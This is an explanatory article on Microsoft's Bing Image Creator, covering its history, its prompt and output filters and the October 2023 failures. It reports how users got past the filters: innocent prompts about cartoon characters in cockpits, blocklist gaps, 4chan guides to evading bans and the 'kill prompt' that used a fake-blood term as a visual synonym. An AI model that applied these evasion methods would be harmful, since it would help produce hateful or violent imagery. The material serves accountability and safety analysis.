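# Bing Image Creator and the failures of its content filters

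## What was Bing Image Creator, and how widely was it used?

Bing Image Creator is a free Microsoft service that generates pictures from written descriptions. Microsoft launched it in March 2023 as part of its search engine, Bing, and for more than two years it ran only on DALL-E, a series of image models from the AI company OpenAI. It became notorious in October 2023. Microsoft had just given every user access to the newest of those models, DALL-E 3, and within days people were making pictures that the service's content rules forbade, including cartoon characters re-enacting the attacks of 11 September 2001. Microsoft tightened its filters, and users then complained that the service was also refusing harmless requests.

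The episode drew attention partly because so many people could take part. The service was free and built into a search engine and a web browser that a very large number of people already had.

### How people used it

A text-to-image generator is a neural network trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures, from which it learns statistical links between words and visual features. Models like DALL-E start from random noise and remove it in steps, with the user's text (the "prompt") steering each step, until a picture remains. Bing's image search, by contrast, finds pictures that already exist. A company that runs a generator cannot review its pictures in advance, as the owner of a photo library can, because each one is made only when somebody asks for it. However, if a prompt closely resembles a recent one, Bing Image Creator may show a saved picture instead of making a new one, according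 to Microsoft's help page for the service, *Frequently asked questions*.

In 2023, users signed in to Bing Image Creator with a personal Microsoft account and typed a prompt on its web page or in Bing's chatbot. The service then generated a small set of images.

Microsoft limited the speed of image generation more than the number of images. Each new account came with 25 "boosts", single-use tokens for faster processing. When DALL-E 3 arrived, existing accounts got 99 boosts a day, according to MSPoweruser's *You can now access DALL-E 3 model for free via Bing Chat*. Users who ran out could continue at a slower speed or trade in Microsoft Rewards points for more boosts. People could earn those points by searching with Bing, among other ways, so the generator also gave them a reason to use the search engine. By the summer of 2026, users got 15 fast creations a day and slower ones after that,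 up to 200 prompts in 24 hours.

These terms made it easy to test the limits of the service. A user whose attempt failed lost a few seconds or minutes and could reword the prompt and try again.

### From the first DALL-E version to DALL-E 3

Microsoft announced Bing Image Creator on 21 March 2023 as part of its preview of a new Bing and a new version of its Edge browser (OnMSFT, 2023). About a month earlier, it had launched Bing Chat, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's language technology. The image generator launched in the chatbot's "creative" mode, on its own web page, and in Edge. It accepted prompts in English first. Microsoft called the model an "advanced version" of DALL-E, Warren reported in *Microsoft's Bing chatbot now lets you create images via OpenAI's DALL-E*. According to Digital Trends' *Bing Image Creator brings DALL-E AI-generated images to your browser*, Microsoft did not explain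 how the model differed from DALL-E 2, the version OpenAI offered at the time.

Pierce (2023), in *You can now use the DALL-E 3 AI image generator inside Bing*, described a rollout of DALL-E 3 over about a week, first to business users of Bing, then to some users of Bing Image Creator, and on 3 October to everyone. MSPoweruser had reported the weekend before the announcement that the model was available free of charge. ChatGPT's paying subscribers got DALL-E 3 only later in October, so for a short while the fastest way to get access to OpenAI's best image model was also free.

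Microsoft promised that the new model would follow prompts more closely, produce more photorealistic images, and improve on hands, faces and lettering, all weak points of earlier generators. It advised users to write longer, more detailed prompts because the model could now act on the detail.

The launch strained Microsoft's servers. MSPoweruser reported "overwhelming demand" and warned that images might take longer for some accounts. Users without boosts waited even longer. Pierce tried unsuccessfully to use the generator on the day of the announcement.

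### One service, several names

Microsoft and the press have also called Bing Image Creator "Image Creator from Designer", "Image Creator in Bing" and "Copilot Designer". These names come from two rounds of rebranding, in which Microsoft renamed Bing Chat "Copilot" and attached the image generator to "Designer", a name it was also using for a separate graphic-design app. Microsoft wrote in *Designer improvements with DALL-E-3 (Bing Image Creator)* (2024), dated 1 October, that "Bing Image Creator is now Designer and Bing Chat is now Copilot".

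Less than three months later, Microsoft was again using the name "Bing Image Creator" when it announced improvements to the service, and the name has remained since. So a news story from early 2024 about "Copilot Designer" and one from 2023 about "Bing Image Creator" may well concern the same service, although a story about "Microsoft Designer" may concern the app.

### How many images

Microsoft reported in *DALL-E 3 now available in Bing Chat and Bing.com/create, for free!* on 3 October 2023 that Bing Image Creator had generated over 1 billion images since launch. In December 2024, it put the total at "billions" in *Bringing more magic to Bing Image Creator* and said image generation was one of the top reasons its users turned to AI.

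The first figure, a billion images between 21 March and 3 October 2023, is the more useful one. It works out at roughly five million images a day over 196 days. Almost all of them must have come from the older DALL-E version, because DALL-E 3 had been available for a week or so at most, and only to some users. The figure therefore indicates how large the audience already was when Microsoft switched the model. DALL-E 3 went almost at once to a public making millions of images a day, which left Microsoft little chance to watch for problems on a small scale first.

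The December 2024 total of "billions" is too vague to show whether use rose or fell after 2023. A total of two billion would mean the daily rate had fallen by more than half, while ten billion would mean it had roughly quadrupled. This figure and the one from 2023 both come from promotional posts, and they count images, of which one prompt usually produced several. A few enthusiasts could account for a large share of the total, so neither figure shows how many people used the tool.

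### Free, and already to hand

Bing Image Creator probably reached people whom paid tools did not, most obviously because it was free. In October 2023, the cheapest way to get DALL-E 3 from OpenAI itself was ChatGPT Plus, which cost $20 a month. Someone who only wanted to see a joke as a picture was unlikely to pay that. Bing Image Creator had no waiting list and required an email address and a Microsoft account, which many owners of Windows computers already had.

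Placement probably mattered as well, because people have to seek out a paid image generator, whereas Microsoft put this one in front of people who had come to do something else. In October 2023 the company was also developing Paint Cocreator, a feature that would bring DALL-E into Paint, the drawing program that comes with Windows, according to OnMSFT. In December 2024 it let users request images directly from the Bing search bar, or from Edge's address bar if Bing was their default search engine. By August 2026 Microsoft was offering the service in over 100 languages and everywhere except Russia and China, according to its product page, *Bing Image Creator*.

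All this is an inference from the tool's price and placement. It is consistent with the number of images created, but confirming it would require data on who the users were and what they had used before.

### The December 2024 update

For the first year or so, users complained mainly about what DALL-E 3 would and would not draw. Complaints about image quality followed in December 2024, when Microsoft began moving users to a new version of the model, labelled PR16, and promised images "twice as fast as before with higher quality". Regular users called the results "plasticky" and lacking in subtlety, according to Windows Latest's *Bing Image Creator DALL-E 3 PR16* (2025), which also found that people in the images looked less real and that the model had become worse at imitating artistic styles and photographic techniques. When Windows Latest first asked, Microsoft replied that it knew of the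 complaints and had nothing to share.

In January 2025, after users complained about an update to Bing Image Creator, Jordi Ribas, the Microsoft executive in charge of search, confirmed a return to the previous version, PR13, as reported in Search Engine Land's *Microsoft reverts Bing Image Creator update amid complaints*. Undoing the change would take weeks, according to *Microsoft is reverting its Bing AI image generator because of quality complaints*.

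The affair had little to do with content rules, but it matters for interpreting tests of the service. More than one version of the model was called "DALL-E 3", and Microsoft could switch versions without changing the name on the page. Two people who typed the same prompt a few months apart may therefore have been using different versions.

### Microsoft's own models, and the end of DALL-E 3

DALL-E 3 stopped being the only model in Bing Image Creator in August 2025, when Microsoft added GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model that handles both text and images. Users could switch between the two for free, according to Microsoft's *Bing Image Creator adds GPT-4o alongside DALL-E3*. GPT-4o returned one image per prompt, while DALL-E 3 returned several. Microsoft added a third model, MAI-Image-1, on 4 November 2025, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 1, debuting in the top 10 on LMArena*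 (2025). It was the first image model that Microsoft had developed entirely by itself, and it debuted in the top 10 on LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for the output they prefer.

Microsoft released a successor, MAI-Image-2, on 19 March 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). In July it declared Bing Image Creator "100% in-house by default", with MAI-Image-2.5 as the standard model (Microsoft AI, *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash*). Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's model development, told Bloomberg that the company's own models were faster, cheaper and better, and that they kept users coming back, according to a summary by the Russian news agency Prime (*Microsoft заменяет модели генерации изображений от OpenAI на собственные*, 2026). Microsoft paid nothing for access to OpenAI's models but had to supply the expensive computing power to run them. On 27 October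 2026 it released MAI-Image-2.6 on Foundry, its platform for developers (Microsoft, 2026).

The date DALL-E 3 itself disappeared from Bing Image Creator is harder to establish. OpenAI stopped offering the model to outside developers on 12 May 2026 and set 30 August as the end of DALL-E in ChatGPT, according to Notebookcheck (2026). Microsoft's business customers had also expected a retirement. In February, Nico (2026) asked for the exact date on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in *Confirmation on DALL·E 3 retirement timeline and extension policy (Azure OpenAI)*. By 22 May 2026, Microsoft was telling Bing Image Creator users that DALL-E 3 would "retire in the coming weeks", that their existing images would stay in their accounts, and that "a dedicated replacement" was on its way.

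Yet three months later, on 25 August, the service's help page still offered DALL-E 3 as a choice. This is weak evidence that the retirement had slipped, because the page was unreliable about which models were running. It offered a choice "between two models" but listed three, an error that had been there since at least June. It also listed GPT-4o as the model for all editing of uploaded images, although Microsoft had announced in July that MAI-Image-2.5 now ran the entire service and had promoted its editing features. The product page was also inconsistent in early August, advertising a second-generation Microsoft model at the top and giving instructions for the first-generation one further down. Microsoft was updating these pages piecemeal, so a mention of DALL-E 3 could easily have remained after the model was retired.

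A later copy of Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions*, however, suggests that DALL-E 3 had been withdrawn. The copy, held by an unofficial mirror site on 2 September 2026, no longer includes the list of models and names only Microsoft's own MAI-Image-2.5-Flash. If the mirror is accurate, Microsoft rewrote the page in the last week of August or the first days of September, at about the time OpenAI was due to end DALL-E in ChatGPT. On this evidence, late summer 2026 is the most likely time for the withdrawal, though Microsoft may have switched the model off earlier. The July announcement is more reliable, and shows that DALL-E 3 was no longer the default by then.

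## How were its content filters meant to work?

Microsoft placed one check before each image was generated and another after. A forbidden request was supposed to fail at one of them, and a user who kept trying was supposed to lose access.

These checks were meant to enforce Microsoft's content policy, which prohibited adult content, graphic violence, hate speech and deceptive material likely to harm the public interest. The policy also prohibited any image that "depicts an act of terrorism", whether or not the image praised it. A cartoon of the 11 September attacks therefore broke the rules even if it was meant as a joke.

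### One prompt's path through the system

A prompt filter checked the text of a request, such as one for a picture of a terrorist attack, before the service made any image. If the filter flagged the text, the user saw a "Content warning" and got no picture. According to Microsoft's *What is Image Creator?*, a help page from the DALL-E 3 period, the system automatically blocked a prompt when it detected that the prompt could lead to a harmful image.

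If a prompt passed, DALL-E 3 began generating a picture. An output filter then checked the picture before the user could see it. If the filter flagged the picture, the user saw the message "Unsafe image content detected" instead. *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023), an article by the investigative journalism group Bellingcat, included screenshots of both messages. Because the messages showed whether the prompt or the picture had failed, they were probably useful to people trying to get round the filters.

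At the launch of DALL-E 3, Microsoft said it had trained its moderation system to avoid nudity, violence, hate speech and illegal activities. The company was already filtering both prompts and images before it adopted that model. In March 2023, its head of search, Jordi Ribas, wrote in Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* that "we block certain prompts and images", and that the company had spent the months since a limited preview working out how to do so.

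Repeated violations of the rules could bring an automatic temporary suspension, and several of those could lead to a permanent one, which the user could appeal. Both the older *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms* and the current *Bing Image Creator and Bing Video Creator Terms of Use* refer to "serious or repeated violations" without giving a number. In July 2023, when the service still ran on the older DALL-E, some users complained of one-hour bans after it refused prompts they considered inoffensive, according to PiunikaWeb (2023).

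### What the prompt filter looked for

Microsoft has described the prompt filter only in outline. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large search engines, including Bing, to assess risks and publish moderation figures. In its first report under that law, Microsoft (2023) wrote that Bing ran classifiers and "content filters" on prompts, including those for Bing Image Creator. Classifiers are machine-learning models that sort text or images into classes such as "allowed" and "violent", but Microsoft did not explain what the content filters were. The report covered 25 August to 30 September 2023, so these checks were in place just before DALL-E 3 was released to everyone.

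Bellingcat's journalists experimented with the prompt filter and concluded that it seemed to use a blocklist, a list of words that cause a refusal. Prompts with certain words failed consistently, while prompts with closely related terms often worked.

404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* reports that in late September the service refused every prompt containing "Julius Caesar" or "Marcus Aurelius", even one about Caesar petting a cat. "Caesar" and "Aurelius" worked on their own, and so did the names of more violent emperors. In March, a user had received a content warning for the single word "Bing", according to Neowin's *Microsoft's Bing Image Creator actually flagged "Bing" with a content warning*.

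A blocklist is the simplest explanation for this pattern. A filter based on the meaning of the whole prompt would be unlikely to allow a prompt for Caligula but block one for Caesar with a cat. But classifiers also make odd mistakes, and an outsider cannot easily distinguish a blocklist from a classifier that reacts strongly to particular phrases. Bing Image Creator may well have used both, with the blocklist as one of the "content filters" that Microsoft did not explain.

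Microsoft's own description also lacks an auditor's backing for this period, so readers have to take much of it on Microsoft's word. Deloitte, which audited Bing's compliance with the DSA for Microsoft (2024), gave no opinion on whether Bing had properly reported its own moderation between August 2023 and May 2024. Microsoft had not formalised enough controls over how it prepared the reports, and Deloitte found the systems too complex to check another way. Deloitte also gave no opinion on the design or operation of Bing's algorithms, but it did not find Microsoft's description false.

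### Content Credentials

Microsoft advertised two main safety features alongside DALL-E 3, a moderation system and Content Credentials. Only the moderation system could block an image. Content Credentials is an invisible digital watermark that records when an image was created and that AI generated it. It follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft co-founded, according to Microsoft (2024).

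Content Credentials can help anyone who checks them find out where an image came from, but they don't block images. A forbidden image that got past the filters would carry the same kind of label as any other image. During the DALL-E 3 period, Microsoft also put a visible watermark in the bottom left corner of each image, but by August 2026 it had made the watermark optional.

### OpenAI's safeguards for DALL-E 3

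OpenAI described its own protections in the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a document about the model's risks, tests and safeguards. Before training the model, OpenAI tried to remove the most explicit sexual and violent images, along with some hate symbols, from the training data.

For DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters on sexual and violent training images and relied more on narrow ones, for categories such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery. The broad filters had biased the model against generating women at all, because women appeared disproportionately often in the sexual images removed. Loosening them reduced that bias and left more images to train on. The filters applied to training images, not users' requests, so the change affected moderation only indirectly, although Bellingcat presented it as a new approach to moderation. A model trained on more violent imagery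 can probably generate more of it, which leaves more for later checks to catch.

The remaining safeguards acted on each request. ChatGPT could refuse to write a prompt for the image model, classifiers checked users' messages, and blocklists covered various kinds of forbidden text. ChatGPT also rewrote prompts before passing them to DALL-E 3, adding detail to vague requests, removing public figures' names and making branded objects generic. For example, it replaced a basketball star's name with "a professional basketball player". The Decoder's article *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* called this rewriting "a stealth moderation system". Finally, image classifiers checked the finished picture and could block it.

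One reason OpenAI checked pictures as well as words was that its testers had found early versions of the system vulnerable to "visual synonyms", innocent descriptions that produce the same picture as a forbidden word. For example, someone might describe what blood looks like without using the word. A blocklist cannot catch such a prompt unless it also bans the innocent words, and a text classifier may not flag it. An image classifier is more likely to catch the result, because the picture looks much the same whichever words produced it.

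### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI described one output classifier in detail, which detects sexual imagery. The company first labelled the training examples by running users' prompts through a text filter, assuming that an unsafe prompt meant an unsafe picture. This worked badly because flagged prompts could still produce harmless pictures. Any service that refuses prompts before generating an image has the same weakness.

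OpenAI then cleaned up the labels with a Microsoft image-rating tool. To teach the classifier to notice small details, it pasted sexual images into harmless ones, covering a fifth of their area. It also pasted harmless images into other harmless ones so that the classifier would not just learn to spot the pasting. The original classifier caught one of 64 difficult pictures, many of which had only a small offensive area. The final version, which examined three sections of each picture rather than just the centre, caught 50. On images from OpenAI's early trial, the share caught rose from 73.5% to 93.9%.

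Early versions of DALL-E 3 occasionally produced suggestive images from innocent prompts. OpenAI found that this happened with both men and women, but was more pronounced for women. In one of its examples, the prompt asked only for a close-up of a woman's shocked face. OpenAI therefore had the system regenerate flagged images while steering the model away from sexual content. At launch, prompts chosen to provoke suggestive images produced them in 0.7% of cases.

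OpenAI ran two tests for images of public figures, each with 500 prompts. In the first, its language model GPT-4 wrote prompts requesting pictures of public figures. An early DALL-E 3 system showed a public figure in 2.5% of the resulting images, and the launch version in none. The second test used prompts from the early trial that OpenAI already knew were likely to produce public figures. With the launch version, about 0.7% of these prompts did so, ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image-generation component refused 29.0%, and the rest produced images without public figures.

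These good results are for DALL-E 3 inside ChatGPT. The chatbot alone refused a third of the trial's prompts, and its rewriting probably explains many of the harmless images. A service without ChatGPT would have needed another way to block those requests. OpenAI noted that its testers could get different results in ChatGPT and through the developer interface because the safeguards sometimes differed. OpenAI published no comparable figures for violence, terrorism or hate speech, the categories that would soon cause Microsoft the most trouble.

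### Which safeguards Bing Image Creator had

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bellingcat in October 2023 that "Microsoft implements their own safety mitigations for DALL·E 3." Microsoft's spokesperson also said the company was putting guardrails and filters in place. By both companies' accounts, Microsoft was responsible for the checks around the model in its own product. OpenAI had trained the model and chosen its training data.

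In practice, the division was less clear. When Microsoft previewed the service with DALL-E 2 in 2022, Microsoft vice president Liat Ben-Zur wrote in *Our commitment to making the new Image Creator from Microsoft Bing* that OpenAI's content filters were one protection and that the two companies were building and testing others together. Ben-Zur added that the service might distort faces as a precaution, though a year later Microsoft was advertising better faces. In the system card, OpenAI thanked the Bing team for its partnership on safe deployment. Some of OpenAI's filters may therefore have run inside Bing Image Creator, but neither company's documents specify which.

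The table compares OpenAI's safeguards with the evidence for similar ones in Microsoft's service.

| Safeguard in ChatGPT | In Bing Image Creator in autumn 2023? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Almost certainly | Inference: the filtering shaped the model that Microsoft used |
| Refusals by ChatGPT | No, though Bing's chatbot may have refused some requests | Inference: the web page had no chatbot between user and model |
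| Prompt classifiers | Yes | Microsoft's first DSA report |
| Blocklists | Probably | Inference from tests by Bellingcat and 404 Media |
| Prompt rewriting | Unclear | Microsoft documented only added detail for ambiguous prompts in its chatbot |
| Output classifiers | Yes, of some kind | Microsoft's launch post and the "Unsafe image content detected" message |

The role of prompt rewriting is the least clear. Microsoft described its chatbot's "prompt enrichment" as a way to give users what they wanted, and didn't mention removing names. 404 Media found that Bing Image Creator refused prompts for Donald Trump and Joe Biden, where ChatGPT might have replaced the name and drawn someone else. This suggests that Microsoft relied more on refusals, at least on the web page. If so, the service had fewer ways to answer a doubtful request with a picture.

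### Under-blocking and over-blocking

Filters can fail by letting through content that the rules forbid (under-blocking) or by refusing content that the rules allow (over-blocking). Microsoft tracks both, but neither its first DSA report nor the *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which covers January to June 2026, gives the results.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that users send 1,000,000 prompts and 10,000 of them are forbidden. A filter that catches 95% of the forbidden prompts and wrongly refuses 2% of the rest lets 500 forbidden prompts through and refuses 19,800 harmless ones. If Microsoft made the filter stricter, so that it caught 99% of forbidden prompts but wrongly refused 5% of the rest, only 100 forbidden prompts would get through, but the filter would refuse 49,500 harmless ones.

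In this example, the stricter filter refuses about 74 more harmless prompts for each extra forbidden one it stops. Harmless prompts far outnumber forbidden ones, so even a low error rate produces many mistakes. About a third of refusals are correct with the looser filter and only a sixth with the stricter one, so most people who see a content warning from either filter have done nothing wrong.

A million prompts is also a small number for this service. Users created an average of roughly five million images a day in 2023, with up to four images per prompt, so they were probably sending more than a million prompts every day.

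Adding an output filter reduces under-blocking but can increase over-blocking. If an output filter stopped 90% of the 500 forbidden images that got past the looser prompt filter, 50 would remain. If it also wrongly blocked 2% of the harmless images, it would add about 19,400 mistaken refusals to the 19,800 from the prompt filter.

Ribas acknowledged from the start, in March 2023, that Microsoft's approach could lead to frustrating over-blocking. He wrote that the company had therefore set up an appeal process and would keep improving its classifiers. Mikhail Parakhin, another Microsoft executive, said the same week that "we seem to be overblocking quite a bit", Neowin reported. The service also notified users that "even safe content can be blocked by mistake", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Bing Image Creator Users Receive Content Warning For Harmless Prompts*.

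A better classifier can ease the trade-off. When OpenAI improved its sexual-imagery classifier, the share of harmless images it wrongly flagged in one test fell from 22.3% to 10.4%, while the share of sexual images it caught barely changed. Those improvements took new training data and repeated testing, whereas making an existing filter stricter or adding words to a blocklist is much quicker.

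## What got past the filters in October 2023, and why?

On 4 October 2023, a day after Microsoft opened DALL-E 3 to everyone, 404 Media's *Bing Is Generating Images of SpongeBob Doing 9/11* reported that Bing Image Creator readily drew Kirby, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob SquarePants flying planes at the Twin Towers. Two of the published prompts contained no forbidden words. One placed SpongeBob "in the cockpit of a plane, flying toward two tall skyscrapers". The other, printed by Kotaku, was nearly identical but used Kirby, the round pink hero of a Nintendo game series, and added New York City as the setting.

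Know Your Meme's *Bing AI Characters Doing 9/11* (2023) identifies the earliest known example of the joke as a picture of Tom and Jerry that a Twitter user posted on 30 September and that gained 66,000 likes in a week. The prompt, visible in the screenshot, named 9/11 but asked for the pair to be shown stopping the attackers. When 404 Media later ran its tests, "9/11", "twin towers" and "World Trade Center" all produced errors. Microsoft may have added those terms to the filter in the meantime, or the filter may have been inconsistent.

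### Why the cartoons passed

The prompt filter had little to detect. People use "cockpit", "plane" and "skyscrapers" in prompts for ordinary pictures, so a blocklist was unlikely to include them. A text classifier could have learned to flag the combination, but those words also describe any pilot approaching a large city. A classifier strict enough to refuse the SpongeBob prompt would probably refuse many of those harmless prompts too.

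The picture then had to pass the output filter. A typical one showed a cheerful cartoon character, such as Kirby, in a cockpit with towers ahead. It showed no collision, fire or blood, so a classifier trained to detect violence would have found none. OpenAI described two kinds of output classifier for DALL-E 3, one for sexual imagery and one for public figures, and these pictures contained neither.

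The viewer's memory of 11 September turned the picture into a joke about terrorism. Kotaku argued that the images were not really of 9/11, just Kirby in a plane near "generic AI-hallucinated skyscrapers", and that people filled in the rest. But MobileSyrup's *Microsoft’s Bing AI creates images of Mickey, Kirby and more* pointed out that the buildings appeared to be the World Trade Center, even though 404 Media's prompt had not mentioned New York. Kotaku itself had written, a few lines before its argument, that the plane was heading for what looked like the twin towers.

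The disagreement bears on how much the output filter could have done. If the towers were generic, the filter had nothing to recognise. If DALL-E 3 was drawing the real buildings, a classifier trained on photographs of them could have flagged the result. It seems likelier that DALL-E 3 drew the real buildings in at least some of the images, because it learned from captioned pictures, and many of those showing a plane close to two tall towers must be of the attacks. The prompt could have led the model to draw the World Trade Center without naming it.

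Kotaku's claim that AI would never be able to understand what it was making or why was too strong. OpenAI was already identifying faces in its test pictures with a version of GPT-4 that accepted images, and a model that can do that can probably also recognize a plane, two towers and what they suggest together. Running such a model on millions of pictures a day would have been slow and expensive in 2023, but not impossible.

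Some of the images that got through did not look innocent. Vice made images of Mickey Mouse holding an AR-15 rifle, armed Lego figures plotting a murder, and Disney characters as guards at Abu Ghraib, the Iraqi prison where American soldiers abused detainees. Unlike a historical allusion, a rifle is visible in the picture, so either the output filter failed to detect the weapons or Microsoft had set it to allow them in cartoons, perhaps because a filter that blocked every weapon would also block pirates and knights.

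People disagreed about whether any of this was harmful. Samantha Cole, who wrote the original story, said in 404 Media's *Behind the Blog* that she had "no problem" with such memes, had made about 50 of them and was using one of Kirby as her desktop background. Stella Biderman, a researcher at the AI research group EleutherAI, told Vice that the key question was who, if anyone, is harmed. Biderman saw no harm in giving silly, unrealistic pictures to people who went looking for them, but thought photorealistic images usable as revenge porn could be harmful. *Bing Image Creator Used to Generate Offensive 9/11-Themed Content Featuring Cartoon Characters*, from the OECD's automated monitor of AI news, labels some articles about the cartoons as reports of actual harm and others as reports of potential harm.

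### The 4chan campaign

The cockpit trick also worked for propaganda. On 5 October, 404 Media's *4chan Uses Bing to Flood the Internet With Racist Images* reported that users of 4chan, an anonymous message board with a large far-right following, were coordinating a campaign to make racist pictures with Bing Image Creator and spread them on other sites. One thread read, "We're making propaganda for fun." It included a visual guide to generating images, adding captions that made them look like political campaign material, and posting them on Telegram, Twitter and Instagram. The first picture in the guide showed an Orthodox Jew flying a plane at the towers, apparently made in the same way as the Kirby images.

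Bellingcat examined the campaign the next day and found photorealistic caricatures of Jews, including one of Orthodox men about to eat a baby. It also found a guide that advised users to make their memes funny, provocative and easy to understand. The guide had spread from /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, to the similar site 8kun and the website of a white supremacist author. An archive of 4chan showed 254 posts on /pol/ since 1 October that mentioned Bing Image Creator's web address.

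The campaign was still going five weeks later. *4chan users are generating images with Nazi imagery and other “propaganda”* (Kaplan, 2023), a study for the left-leaning watchdog Media Matters, found that /pol/ users had linked to the generator more than 300 times since late September. The threads containing these links had at least 100,000 replies in total, many with an apparent AI image. After the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October, users also made supposedly pro-Israel pictures, seemingly to inflame opinion about the war.

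Bellingcat's 254 posts in under a week and Kaplan's 300 or so cases in six weeks probably measure different things, so the lower rate doesn't show that the campaign had nearly stopped. Kaplan's cases averaged more than 300 replies each, which suggests that most were whole threads, whereas Bellingcat counted single posts. Neither count gives the number of images, since a post with a link may contain a dozen pictures or only a complaint about the filters.

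Users in the threads complained a lot about Microsoft's filters and suspensions. Kaplan found that the threads contained warnings that certain "buzzwords" would eventually get a user temporarily suspended, and a link to a document on how to avoid censorship by Bing. One document included a stated hope of collecting enough pictures to make similar ones on the users' own computers, without Bing. But users stayed with Bing Image Creator because, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal, 4chan posts recommended it as the "quick method" and users considered its restrictions flimsier than those of other tools.

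That report also contains the best evidence on how widely the pictures spread. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, traced 43 images from the 4chan campaign and found that they were viewed 2.2 million times on X (formerly Twitter) between 5 October and 16 November. Paying subscribers, whose posts X promotes, made more than half of the posts. The centre reported 66 posts to X as hate speech, and X took visible action on three.

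These figures reflect X's role as much as Microsoft's. Views were very uneven, with one post passing half a million by mid-December, and they do not measure persuasion. The researchers did not establish how many of the 43 images came from Bing Image Creator rather than another generator. *Propaganda for Fun*, by the ADL, an American organisation that monitors antisemitism, dates the first such threads to around September 2023 and cautions that not all hateful AI memes can be traced to the 4chan campaign.

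The practice continued into 2024. For *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces*, Gaba and De Cristofaro (2025) collected about 900 images, all from April to July 2024, from the 4chan threads and a related X account that reposted 4chan material. Using detection software and manual review, they identified 66 distinct AI-generated pictures, of which 19 were racist, 19 antisemitic and six Nazi-themed, with some overlap. Users of the threads discussed DALL-E more than any other generator, but the study did not trace the pictures to particular tools. The sample is also small, and most of it came from the X account, so it probably overrepresents whatever that account's owner found striking.

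### Was Bing worse than its rivals?

Bellingcat also tested whether Bing Image Creator was unusually easy to abuse, starting with its prompt filter. The filter refused the word "Nazi" and the names of the most notorious concentration camps, but it often allowed the names of particular Nazi military units and less famous camps. Apparently, somebody had listed only the terms that came to mind. DALL-E 3 had also learned the obscure terms, so it could draw the subjects missing from the list.

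Bellingcat then gave one such prompt, which put Winnie-the-Pooh in a Nazi role, to Bing Image Creator, Midjourney, Leonardo AI and Stable Diffusion. All four accepted it, but Bing Image Creator's pictures consistently included more explicit symbols, such as swastikas and Nazi eagles, while Midjourney seemed particularly good at keeping them out.

A second prompt, again with Winnie-the-Pooh, described a scene resembling an Islamic State execution without naming the group. DALL-E 3 drew it almost as written, although in one picture it swapped the roles of the bear and the prisoner. Rival image generators got the scene wrong. In some of their pictures nobody was kneeling, and one flag read "Pooh".

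In this case, the rival models did not refuse the request, but they drew too poorly to produce the same picture. Better versions of them might have produced it. DALL-E 3 followed long prompts closely, whether or not they were harmless. A model that renders detail reliably gives users more ways around a blocklist, because they can describe a forbidden scene piece by piece and expect the pieces to end up in the right places.

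Bing Image Creator's ability to reproduce logos also made it easier to misuse. Bellingcat found that it would usually display a company's logo prominently when asked, and that other generators copied logos much less accurately. Bellingcat got it to replace the militants' flag with one for the snack brand Doritos while leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. A 4chan user had already used the same ability to make a fake Pixar film poster about the Holocaust. Bellingcat's results suggest that Bing Image Creator either didn't rewrite brand names, as ChatGPT did, or didn't do so effectively.

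The article shows the four generators side by side on only two prompts, and doesn't report how many images Bellingcat made or how often each tool refused. Image generators give different results each time, so a handful of pictures can mislead. This journalist's test is good evidence that Bing Image Creator could easily produce such images, but weaker evidence that its filters were worse than other generators'.

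### Josh McDuffie's "kill prompt"

A case with far more violent pictures allowed a better comparison of filters. In early October, Josh McDuffie, a 30-year-old Canadian in an online community that made provocative AI art, began asking Bing Image Creator for scenes of extreme violence. After some experimenting, he found wording that got past the filters and called it the "kill prompt". Geoffrey Fowler reported the case in his Washington Post column *Microsoft says its AI is safe* (2023).

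The prompt was in plain English. Instead of blood, McDuffie named a harmless substance that film-makers use to imitate it. Variants of the prompt produced realistic pictures of women and members of ethnic minorities with gruesome injuries, then of politicians and celebrities, including Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton and Pope Francis. Fowler withheld the full wording, so it is unclear how McDuffie got recognisable politicians from a service that had refused prompts for Trump and Biden in late September. OpenAI's own testers had found that hints about a public figure's identity could be enough without the name.

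Both of Microsoft's checks failed here, and the second failure is harder to excuse than it was with Kirby because the pictures showed open wounds, which an image classifier can detect without knowing any history. The words were innocent, but they were an example of the visual synonyms that OpenAI had already warned about in its system card on 3 October.

McDuffie decided that his experiments had gone too far and reported them. Microsoft had just launched a "bug bounty" for Bing's AI features, a scheme that pays outsiders up to $15,000 for finding vulnerabilities. Microsoft rejected his report after two days because the problem did not meet its requirements for a security vulnerability. McDuffie described the problem differently and tried again, and Fowler then submitted the prompt. Both got the same rejection.

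Those rejections were arguably reasonable, since bug bounties traditionally cover flaws that let an attacker steal data or take control of a system, and a gory picture does neither. But Fowler also used Microsoft's form for reporting problematic content from Image Creator, and heard nothing for a week. Microsoft conceded on 27 November that "in this instance there is more we could have done", but only after he had contacted the company as a journalist and eventually called its head of communications.

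On 5 December, Microsoft told Fowler that it had improved its safety mechanisms and would catch similar prompts in future. McDuffie's exact prompt stopped working, but with a few words changed, the service still produced people with injured necks and faces. Fowler made one such picture of Biden on 26 December. The new images were less bloody, and the "unsafe content" message sometimes appeared. The fix seems to have mainly targeted the wording Microsoft had received, although the milder images suggest it had some wider effect.

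Fowler also tried the prompt on about half a dozen competing generators, and all but one rejected it. The most telling result was that DALL-E 3, the same model Bing used, also rejected it when he used it through OpenAI. The difference probably lay in the checks around the model, as The Decoder's *Microsoft Bing Image Creator generates images of politicians' mangled heads* also concluded. Microsoft did not explain why it hadn't used OpenAI's safeguards. One prompt cannot show that OpenAI's defences were better in general, especially since McDuffie had tuned this one against Microsoft's.

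### Were the users to blame?

Microsoft told Bellingcat, Vice and The Washington Post, in nearly the same words, that some people were trying to use Image Creator "in ways that were not intended", as with any new technology. Its content policy likewise told users not to create anything that could harm others. Fowler took this to mean that Microsoft considered McDuffie the problem.

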